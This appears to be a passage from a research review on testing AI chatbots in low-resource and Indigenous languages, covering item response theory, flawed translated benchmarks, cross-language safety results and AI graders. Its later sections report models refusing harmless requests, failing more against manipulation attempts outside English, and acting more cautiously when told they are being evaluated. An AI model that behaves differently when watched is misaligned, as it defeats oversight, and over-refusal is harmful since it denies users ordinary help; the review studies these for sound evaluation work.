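- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability equals difficulty, θ − b is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The table shows two questions with a difficulty of 0 but different discrimination.

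| Model's ability (θ) | Chance of a correct answer if a = 1 | Chance of a correct answer if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

For multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a guessing parameter, c, which makes the probability of a correct answer c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)). With four options, c might be 0.25. A model with an ability of 1 would then have an 80% chance of answering the first question correctly, instead of 73%.

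Researchers estimate these numbers by giving the same questions to many models, recording which answers are right, and using software to find the values that best fit the results. This requires models that differ in ability. If all of them are guessing, as they nearly were on the Bribri grammar task, researchers can learn almost nothing from their answers about which questions are hard.

### How one question can change a comparison

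Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when a question's difficulty (b) differs between languages for test-takers of equal ability (θ).

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot needs more work in Aymara or in Quechua. It translates ten questions into both languages, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The chatbot's true ability is 1.0 in Aymara and 1.2 in Quechua, so its expected scores are 73% and 77%. But the Quechua translator mistranslates one question, which raises its difficulty to 3. The chatbot's chance of answering that question correctly falls from 77% to 14%, which lowers its expected Quechua score to 71%. The ministry then spends its money on improving the chatbot's Quechua, even though its Aymara is weaker.

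Finding such a question takes an extra step, because IRT gives each language its own scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers line up the two scales using anchor items, questions they assume are equally hard in both languages. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.5 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. The two scales are then 0.8 apart. If another question has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 2.5 in Swahili, the difference is 2.3. The offset between the scales accounts for 0.8 of this, and the remaining 1.5 is DIF.

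DIF can occur even when the translation is good. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, discuss a broader requirement called measurement invariance. It means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whatever their group. If this fails, either the test is flawed or the ability itself is not the same in each group. Sühr and colleagues write about giving human tests to AI, but the same two possibilities exist for languages. A legal question may show DIF because the translator made a mistake, or because knowing the law means something different where another law applies.

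### How many questions shift?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open models on MGSM in 11 languages and on Global MMLU in seven. They compared the languages using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the questions rank in the same order in every language and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. A problem that is hard in English therefore tends to be hard in other languages too, but one that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so elsewhere.

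Many individual questions also changed in difficulty. On average, 48% of the MGSM problems tested and 32% of the MMLU questions showed differential item functioning (DIF) compared with English. Across both tests, the average shift would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points if that chance were otherwise 50%.

Swahili stood out on MMLU, where 69% of questions had shifted, compared with 21% to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. The average Swahili shift was 2.7, only a little smaller than the shift in the Quechua example. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest share of shifted questions, at 63%.

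Dhar and colleagues link these differences to how closely a language is related to English. Their MMLU figures only partly support this, since Japanese and Chinese are unrelated to English but had hardly more shifted questions than German. A shortage of text in the language seems a more likely cause. Shipibo-Konibo and Inuktitut are unrelated to English and also have little text, so we would expect many shifted questions in them under either explanation. The study did not test this because neither benchmark included an Indigenous language of the Americas, the Arctic or the Pacific.

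The order of question difficulty was steadier in science and medicine (W = 0.65) than in other subjects (0.56). Yet 45% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had DIF, the highest share of any subject group, compared with 26% in medicine and 24% in the humanities. A steady order does not make individual science questions safe to translate, because if questions differ widely in difficulty, many can become easier or harder without changing the order.

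A community that can translate only half of a test might want to choose the questions that were most informative in English. Dhar and colleagues tried this between pairs of languages. On MMLU, questions chosen with the simplest statistical model, which estimates only difficulty, ranked new language models much as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.88. Adding discrimination and guessing to the statistical model lowered the correlation to 0.73.

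All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do poorly on different questions. Some of the shifted MGSM problems are probably mistranslations, because Dhar and colleagues cite the original release rather than Google's corrected one. A translator can fix those without changing the model.

### What Icelandic speakers found

Statistics can show that a question has shifted, but someone who knows the language has to find out why. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table shows six of the benchmarks. EuroEval and the company Miðeind each run a public ranking of models in Icelandic.

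| Test | Source of the Icelandic items | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | machine translation | 250 | none valid |
| MMLU | machine translation | 28 | under 10% valid |
| ARC (EuroEval) | machine translation | 112 | 20% valid |
| ARC (Miðeind) | machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% valid |
| MultiWikiQA | an AI model, from Wikipedia | 250 | under 50% valid |
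| WinoGrande | human translation and localisation | 109 | none severely flawed |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both Icelandic versions of ARC, a test of US school science. One item in EuroEval's version is just the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. Miðeind's version replaced foreign names, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about the process he invented for milk. It is also unclear why anyone would use a question about low rainfall in Nevada to test a model for Icelanders.

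Tests can contain wrong answers even when they use human translators or original text. Belebele, a reading test, reports using only human translators, but the correct answer to one Icelandic item is the bird turkey instead of the country, which suggests that a translator relied on software. Another test, ScaLA, uses original Icelandic text, mostly speeches in parliament. Its "ungrammatical" sentences were created by deleting or swapping words, but no Icelandic speakers checked the results, and some sentences labeled ungrammatical were still correct.

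The audit has limits. The annotators often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. Their agreement was low for some tests, including MMLU, although none of them called any HellaSwag item valid. The audit also did not measure how the flaws affected models' scores. A model can sometimes work around an error, as most did with an MGSM problem in which the German version said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday".

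Machine translation into Icelandic is relatively good. In a 2024 comparison, human judges gave the best system 84.9 out of 100 and human translators 93.1. Translation software is much weaker for most Indigenous languages, so unchecked machine-translated tests in those languages would probably be worse than the Icelandic ones.

### What a perfect translation would still leave out

A translated test covers only what the original covers, and even a large English test may cover much less of the world than it seems to. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI. They counted 362 questions about the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Colombia accounts for 128 of these, including 117 about the year a municipality was founded, all of which the researchers traced to one contributor.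 Without Colombia, questions about the Global South make up only 5.4% of the test.

The founding dates also show how a test's format can restrict its content. SimpleQA accepts only questions with a single, indisputable answer. The official founding date of Sonsón, a Colombian municipality, fits this rule more easily than the history of the people who lived there before it was founded, especially if their descendants passed that history on orally. Translating SimpleQA into an Indigenous language would not change the rule.

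Zahra and colleagues also scored every question from 0 to 2 on six cultural weaknesses, such as dependence on English-language sources. These scores deserve less weight than the counts. Automated rules produced most of the scores, and when two people scored a sample of 52 questions, their agreement on two of the six scales was worse than chance even after they had discussed their differences. The paper also compares regions, but two of its regional averages are below 1 even though no question scored below 1. A comparison set of 50 questions did much better on the same scales, but the researchers had written it for that purpose.

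Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from a public Chatbot Arena collection. Of these, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Zahra and colleagues conclude that Arena's rankings reflect the preferences of English-speaking early adopters. The sample is old and contains conversations rather than votes, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about using Arena's votes to check tests in small languages, whose speakers may hardly have voted.

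### Translated, localised and native-authored questions

The clinic in the Peruvian Amazon could obtain test questions in three ways:

- **Translated:** An English question about taking a pharmacy cold remedy with blood pressure tablets, put into Shipibo-Konibo as it stands.
- **Localised:** The same question, but about a remedy that the village health post stocks.
- **Native-authored:** A question that a Shipibo-Konibo health worker writes about a plant remedy, because patients keep asking about it.

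The translated question costs the least to produce and, if the translation is sound, allows the closest comparison with English. The localised question is more realistic, but changing the remedy may also have changed the difficulty. Icelandic WinoGrande suggests that careful people can localise a test well, while Louis Guðmundsson shows the danger of doing it automatically.

Questions written by native speakers are the most relevant to the clinic, but their scores are the hardest to compare across languages. If the chatbot scores 80% on English questions and 60% on questions that Shipibo-Konibo speakers wrote, the second set may be harder. Quality control also takes more people. For MultiLoKo, separate reviewers checked each question and two more people answered it, so that the team could discard questions with wrong or ambiguous answers.

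Hupkes and Bogoychev took their topics from the 6,000 most-visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Shipibo-Konibo has no Wikipedia, so its speakers would need another source of topics, such as questions patients have already asked the clinic.

### Can shared questions keep both comparison and relevance?

A test could combine translated questions with native-authored ones that cover what matters locally. The translated questions would serve as anchors that put both languages on one scale, so IRT could estimate how hard the local questions are even though they have no English counterpart. The clinic could then see whether a score of 60% reflected a weak chatbot or hard questions.

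This works only if the anchors are equally hard in both languages. Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. This can exclude questions whose difficulty changes relative to the others, but it can't reveal a shift that affects every question equally. If stiff wording made all the anchors harder by the same amount, the software's estimate of ability in that language would fall by the whole effect. Questions whose ranking was stable in 11 languages may also change rank in a twelfth.

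The anchors and the local questions must also depend on the same ability. A chatbot may answer questions about standard medicines well but fail those about Amazonian plants. A single ability score would then hide the weakness that matters most to the patient with the plant remedy, so the clinic would need a separate score for each subject.

Clinical questions that annotators judged culturally neutral are reasonable candidates for anchors. But about a quarter of the medical questions in Dhar and colleagues' study had DIF, so test developers would need to start with more candidates than they expected to keep. Bilingual speakers could reject bad translations before any model was tested on them. The statistical check would also need a range of models that do better than guessing in Shipibo-Konibo, and there may not be enough of them yet.

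The clinic needs anchors only if it wants to compare languages. It can use native-authored questions alone to test whether a chatbot answers the clinic's patients safely, with local health workers setting the standard for acceptable answers in advance.

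## Do safety test results in English hold in other languages?

In 2023 and 2024, several research teams found that chatbots refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in English. Newer tests mostly show smaller gaps, and some models now fail most often in English. An English safety score can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety in another language, depending on the model and the kind of harm. Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals in languages with millions of speakers. A patient at the clinic in the Peruvian Amazon also faces dangers that refusal tests don't measure, such as a wrong dose or an answer she cannot understand.

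### More harm and less relevance

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and measured two things:

- The following rate is the share of all answers that showed GPT-4 had recognised the request, whether it then helped or refused.
- The harmful rate is the share of those relevant answers that helped with the harm.

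In the high-resource languages, the following rate was at least 98% and the harmful rate at most 2%. In the low-resource languages, following rates ranged from 65% to 82% and harmful rates from 25% to 38%. Speakers of these languages therefore got more harmful answers and more useless ones. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) calls this combination the "dual curse".

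One of the nine low-resource languages was Māori, which makes this a rare safety result for an Indigenous language. GPT-4 had a following rate of 74% and a harmful rate of 32% in Māori, which means that out of 100 answers, about 26 were irrelevant, 24 helped with the request and 50 refused it. Its safety score could therefore be 50%, 68% or 76%, depending on whether irrelevant answers count as failures, are excluded or count as safe. In Spanish or French the three scores would be the same, because GPT-4 gave no irrelevant answers in those languages.

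The Māori result is weak evidence about today's chatbots. GPT-4, which is several generations old, both wrote and graded the answers. Software translated the requests into Māori and the answers back into English, so some of the irrelevant answers may have been sensible replies to badly translated requests.

Recent papers still cite the old figures. Lucas and colleagues give a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80% for low-resource languages. Both numbers come from Shen and colleagues' summary, but the results for the nine individual languages average 30% and 74%. Lucas and colleagues also cite the same 2024 paper, which tested GPT-4, for their opening claim about GPT-5. In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues still described greater vulnerability in low-resource languages as a consistent finding, relying partly on early tests of GPT-4. New evidence is scarce. Of the 207 safety studies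 that Lucas and colleagues reviewed, only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Before any safety training, the open model Llama 2 gave harmful responses 77% of the time in high-resource languages and 80% of the time in low-resource ones. Its developer's safety training cut the rate by more than 40 points in high-resource languages but by only 23 points in low-resource ones. Most of the gap therefore arose because safety training worked less well in low-resource languages.

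### A joint test by government institutes

Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom have since run a joint test, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated 699 English requests into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations, which numbered over 6,000. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to manipulate a model into ignoring its rules.

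The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and published the results as "Model A" and "Model B" without revealing which was which. Human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. In every language, both models scored within roughly 10% to 15% of their English results.

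A small drop in a high score can mean many more failures. If a model's acceptable answers fall from 88% in English to 78% in another language, its failures rise from 12 to 22 in every 100 answers.

The gap also varied with the type of harm. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, about 8% below the best of them for Model A and 14% for Model B. Both models were weakest against manipulation, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers in this category only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single harm type, so a Kiswahili speaker might get safer answers by changing models than by switching to English.

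The Canadian team found about as many unacceptable answers in Cantonese as in English, but often to different requests. A developer who fixed only the English failures would have left many of the Cantonese ones in place. The team wrote its translations for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those standards, some of the requests no longer tested misuse.

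Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested only two models, usually with one run per language and few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. They ran only part of the test in some languages. Translated requests could keep foreign names, which made them less natural. All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, so the test offers no direct evidence about small Indigenous languages.

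### Separating the model, the language and the request

A failure rate alone doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be less safe in Swahili, Swahili may make every request harder to handle, or the translation of one request may have gone wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) used item response theory (IRT) to separate these possibilities.

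The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the companies' smaller, faster versions. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. In a sample, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

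Zhang and colleagues adapt the usual IRT formula by replacing "correct" with "safe" and splitting both ability and difficulty into parts:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is the model's general safety.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe that model is in the language tested.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty of the language for all requests.
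- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language, which is a form of differential item functioning (DIF).
- α (alpha) is the request's discrimination.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English. The table gives an invented example with α = 1, in which a model is slightly less safe in Swahili and one of the two requests has a large additional gap specific to it.

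| Case | Ability (θ + δ) | Difficulty (β + γ + τ) | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either request in English | 2.0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 88% |
| An ordinary request in Swahili | 2.0 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.2 + 0 | 82% |
| A request with its own gap in Swahili | 2.0 − 0.3 | 0 + 0.2 + 1.5 | 50% |

A developer could respond to the 82% by improving the model's safety training in Swahili. For the 50%, the developer should first ask a Swahili speaker to read the request.

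The zero point of an item response theory (IRT) scale is arbitrary in each language, so distinguishing "all models are less safe in Swahili" from "Swahili is harder" depends entirely on statistical assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also assume that τ is close to zero for most requests, and they use 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages as anchors. Comparisons between models within one language depend less on these choices.

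After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the non-anchor requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and the gaps for discrimination were smaller.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. It mattered more in extreme cases, where native speakers found six severe mistranslations. They also examined 30 well-translated requests with very large gaps and judged that 12 contained an idea foreign to the culture or seemed less harmful once translated. That sample was small and covered only Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

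### Why some models fail most often in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, and 6 of the 16 did worst in English. DeepSeek's differences between languages were small because its overall failure rate was only about 3%. Grok's were large, with failures in 22.0% of English responses and 12.3% of Bengali ones. OpenAI's models showed the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

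Failure to understand the requests does not seem to explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model sort Grok's safe responses into genuine refusals and signs of incomprehension. Only 2.2% showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in each low-resource language. They also read 300 responses from the models that did worst in English and found detailed help in English but short refusals in the other languages.

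This check is convincing for Grok in the languages tested, but the researchers did not run the full check on the other model families. It also provides little evidence about languages that models handle very poorly. Even Javanese, the least-resourced language in the study, has around 80 million speakers.

On a second test, XSafety, 22 of the 53 configurations again did worst in English, but eight more OpenAI configurations joined the group and eight Grok ones left it. Whether a model does worst in English therefore depends partly on the questions. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that these results arise simply because requests written in English work best in English, since XSafety used a different translation method. But both tests rely on translation, so the second result doesn't fully rule out this explanation. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that other models did worse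 outside English on exactly the same requests.

Some information did carry over between languages. When Zhang and colleagues predicted one language's results from those in the other nine, their model achieved an AUC of 0.875. Given a safe response and an unsafe one, it would assign the safe response a higher chance of being safe about 87.5% of the time. Results in English and other major languages can thus help identify which AI models and requests are likely to produce unsafe responses in other languages, but they are less helpful for predicting how often this will happen.

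A study from Kazakhstan suggests that a high safety score can come from poor understanding. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models in Kazakh and Russian, and eight scored higher in Kazakh, even though far less text exists in that language. The researchers suspect that the models often missed the danger in a Kazakh question and gave vague, harmless information. The models also refused outright much less often in Kazakh.

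The two question sets differed because only the Russian one included questions about Russia. On 500 matched questions, GPT-4o and Claude were still safer in Kazakh, but Llama-3.1-70B and the Russian model YandexGPT were safer in Russian. Many people in Kazakhstan mix the two languages, so the study also mixed them within the same 500 questions. Llama gave 414 safe responses to the mixed questions, compared with 450 in Kazakh and 466 in Russian. YandexGPT gave 464, more than in either language alone. A bilingual community therefore can't assume that a model will be about as safe with mixed speech as it is with each language separately.

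### What "less than 10% of the English refusal signal" means

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) examined models' internal workings instead of grading their answers. For its dataset, LoDNA, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote them to fit local life. The study used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than leading chatbots.

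As a language model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference can be pictured as an arrow, which they call the English refusal direction (r_en). They then calculated the same kind of arrow for each African language (r_L) and measured how far it pointed in the English direction:

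retained component = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

Suppose the English arrow is 10 units long and points east, and the Twi arrow goes 1 unit east and 9 units north. The retained component is 1 divided by 10, or 10%. But the Twi arrow is about 9 units long, so the model separates harmful from harmless requests almost as strongly in Twi as in English, though in a different direction.

Oppong and colleagues report results for three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, at one middle layer. In 11 of the 12 model-language combinations, the retained component was between −8% and 9%. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. Rewriting the questions to fit local life made little difference to these figures, so changing the language seems to have mattered more than changing the content.

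A retained component of 5% does not mean that a model refuses 5% as often as in English. Earlier studies, mostly in languages with more text, found that models use a shared direction for refusal across languages. Oppong and colleagues' results suggest that this sharing breaks down in the four African languages, but a model could still refuse through a different internal route. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. Testing whether the missing signal causes failures would require strengthening it inside a model and seeing whether refusals increased.

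The researchers tried to connect the signal to behaviour by calculating how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was about 1%. The published results do not include the same figure for English, so this is hard to interpret. A model can also refuse in other words, or in French when the question was in Twi. The models often repeated themselves or corrupted the Amharic script, so much of the problem may be weak language ability.

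Native speakers who read the answers provided more direct evidence. Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other African languages, which fits its stronger internal signal. Mistral answered a harmful request in clear, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension of the language or the request does not explain its failure to refuse.

### How IndicSafe arrives at 12.8% agreement

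Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report in *IndicSafe* that safety verdicts agree across languages for only 12.8% of questions. They used a very strict count, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that models behave almost at random when the language changes.

Native speakers translated 500 English questions into twelve South Asian languages, and ten models answered them all. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A question counts as agreement only if a model's answers in all the languages receive the same label. If a model refuses a harmful request in eleven languages and gives a safe warning in the twelfth, the question counts as disagreement, even though none of the answers is harmful.

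Requiring all twelve labels to match also makes full agreement unlikely, even for fairly consistent models. If each answer independently has an 84% chance of receiving the usual label for its question, all twelve will receive it only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Grading errors reduce agreement further. If a judge mislabelled 5% of a perfectly consistent model's answers at random, only 54% of questions would show full agreement.

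The paper also gives a consistency figure for each model, from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. These must come from a more lenient calculation than the overall 12.8%, because an average over the models can't be lower than the lowest model's figure. For questions that were harmful in English, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report majority agreement of 63.3%. This and the figures for individual models give a better idea than 12.8% of how much behaviour changed, but they still show a lot of real inconsistency. For example, answers to one question about caste superiority were unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

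Models differed much more than the headline suggests. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.6%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B, a small, older model. Factual errors counted as unsafe, so some of Qwen's failures were probably mistakes rather than help with harmful requests.

### Harms that refusal tests miss

When a patient asks whether garlic can cure cancer, one of the health questions in IndicSafe, the chatbot should say no and encourage her to get treatment, rather than refuse to answer. A test that only counts refusals gives no credit for this answer and may miss a dangerous one. IndicSafe grades accuracy, but its overall unsafe rate combines medical errors with insults and help with crime, so a health service can't use that rate to estimate the risk of bad medical advice.

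The Kazakh study reports these harms separately. Llama-3.1-70B had a slightly better overall safety score in Kazakh than in Russian, but on 472 questions about false or misleading information, including on medicine and law, it gave 27 unsafe answers in Kazakh and 4 in Russian. A clinic that relied on the overall score would have thought the model was safer in Kazakh, even though it misinformed people more often in that language.

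Claude and GPT-4o both scored higher on safety overall in Kazakh than in Russian, but they gave more unsafe answers in Kazakh on 530 questions about discrimination and hate. Claude gave 26 unsafe answers in Kazakh and 1 in Russian, while GPT-4o gave 41 and 6. Models may detect an insult in a major language but miss one that only local people would understand.

Questions about Kazakhstan itself made up 28% of the Kazakh questions but drew about 70% of the unsafe answers from both Claude and GPT-4o. Many concerned politics and disputed history, so the exact share would differ in another country. A safety test with only translated general questions would have missed most of these models' failures.

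This problem can also affect people who speak a major language. Lucas and colleagues cite tests of harmful-content filters on 50 English dialects, in which accuracy fell substantially. They do not report results for Indigenous communities, but the finding is relevant to people who would normally use a chatbot in a local variety of English.

Models can also fail by refusing harmless requests. IndicSafe includes 125 harmless questions per language, such as what the capital of the Indian state of Kerala is. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, and Llama 4, a much newer model, refused 23.2% in Telugu. Some safety tests even count such refusals as safe. Zhang and colleagues found that 45 of the 315 requests in their main test were harmless or mostly harmless, although its makers had presented them all as harmful. One request was for help stopping criminals from using the writer's credit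 card, and a model that refused would have counted as safe.

Gibberish is harder to classify. In the joint test, models produced more incoherent or invented text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in the better-resourced languages. When asked in Telugu about a Japanese man's family, one model wrote incomprehensible sentences, then switched to English and described an American actress. Native speakers in Oppong and colleagues' study found Bible verses in the middle of unrelated Twi answers. People are unlikely to act on answers like these, but a patient might act on one where only the dose or the word "not" was wrong.

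### Do models behave differently when they know they are being tested?

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does with ordinary users. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues examined whether this holds in different languages by testing four open models in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave each model the same requests with different introductions, one of which said that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

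This notice raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the five Indian languages. With it, the models refused about as often in the Indian languages as in English. A tester who saw only these results could conclude that there was no language gap, although ordinary users would still experience one.

The notice also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English. The test setting therefore made the models look safer and less helpful than they would be in normal use, especially in the Indian languages.

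Garg and colleagues compared two milder notices to check how much of the change came from the idea of a safety test. According to one, the company logged responses to improve its service; according to the other, a safety team reviewed the logs. Mentioning the safety team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points, even though the notice never used the words "test" or "evaluation". Real test questions may contain subtler clues, so the effect in an ordinary benchmark could be smaller. The study also left out the largest models and those that reason before they answer.

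Testers can reduce this problem by writing requests that sound like those of ordinary users and by comparing answers with and without signs of a test. They also need to ask each question several times, because Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same request varied more between safe and unsafe in low-resource languages than in English. Single runs, which make up most of the joint test, are therefore least reliable in low-resource languages, where testers also have the least evidence.

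### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from testing different models. Zhang and colleagues found that English was the weakest language for Grok but not for most OpenAI models. In the Kazakh study, YandexGPT scored 93.6% in Russian and 80.3% in English, which suggests that a model may be safest in the language its developer worked on most. Small open models often follow the older pattern. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

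That gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because zero failures in 75 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and because software did both the translation and the grading. Gaikwad also dropped a set of copyright questions because they measured ability instead of safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so it would have appeared to respect copyright better in Yoruba.

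Even results for one model family can seem contradictory. Grok had the lowest unsafe rate in IndicSafe and the highest failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different versions of Grok and different questions. A quarter of IndicSafe's questions were harmless, and many others concerned religion, caste or politics. Zhang and colleagues mainly used requests meant to obtain harmful help, and a model that discusses caste carefully can still give too much help with a crime.

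The studies also differ in what they count as a failure:

| Study | Incoherent answer | Refusal of a harmless request | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | lowers the following rate but not the harmful rate | not tested | not counted |
| Zhang and colleagues | treated as missing | counts as safe | not counted separately |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | ambiguous | refusal, with separate rates for harmless questions | unsafe |
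| Garg and colleagues | unusable | reported separately | not counted |

These choices could decide the result in Shipibo-Konibo, though they make little difference in languages that models know well, where incoherent answers are rare. No study described here tested safety in Shipibo-Konibo, and the newer models that Vasselli and colleagues tested understood little of it. A chatbot might produce few harmful answers in the language because it rarely understood the question. If developers then improved its Shipibo-Konibo without also working on safety, it could become both more useful and more dangerous. A clinic would need to repeat its safety test after such an update, even if the chatbot had passed before.

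## Can AI graders replace speakers of the language?

In many of the safety studies so far, another language model, called an AI judge, decided whether a chatbot's answers were acceptable. AI judges can do some of this work, but speakers of the language are needed to find out which parts. Published comparisons suggest that judges are fairly good at telling a clear refusal from clear help with a harmful request. They are much less reliable at judging whether an answer is correct and natural in a language with little digital text. None of the comparisons below covers an Indigenous language of the Americas, the Arctic or the Pacific.

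### Why testers use automatic grading

Researchers use AI graders mainly because there are so many answers to grade. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million, which would take one person about 16 years of full-time work at one minute each. A small language may also have few speakers who read it comfortably, have the time and know the subject.

An older alternative is a similarity score, which compares an answer with a reference text. Some of these scores, such as chrF++, count shared letters and words. Others, such as BGE-M3, turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. These scores are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but a good answer can score low if it is worded differently from the reference. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) added an AI judge to its similarity scores because a language tutor can explain a word well in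 many ways.

### How to measure agreement with people

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can mislead when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are unacceptable, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 95% of the time and miss every failure.

Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

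κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The joint test by government institutes provides a real example. Vij and colleagues report how a judge and human annotators in Japan graded 400 answers that one model gave in Japanese:

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
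| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

- They agreed on 319 + 41 = 360 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.90.
- The judge accepted 89.75% of the answers and people accepted 79.75%. By chance, both would accept 71.6% of them and both would reject 2.1%, so the chance agreement is about 0.737.
- Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737) = 0.62.

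This judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers, even though its kappa was above 0.6, a level commonly described as "substantial" agreement. A tester who relied on it would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the second model, raw agreement was higher, at 95%, but kappa was 0.52 and the judge found only 11 of the 30 unacceptable answers. Anyone using a judge for safety needs to know what share of failures it misses, which neither raw agreement nor kappa shows directly.

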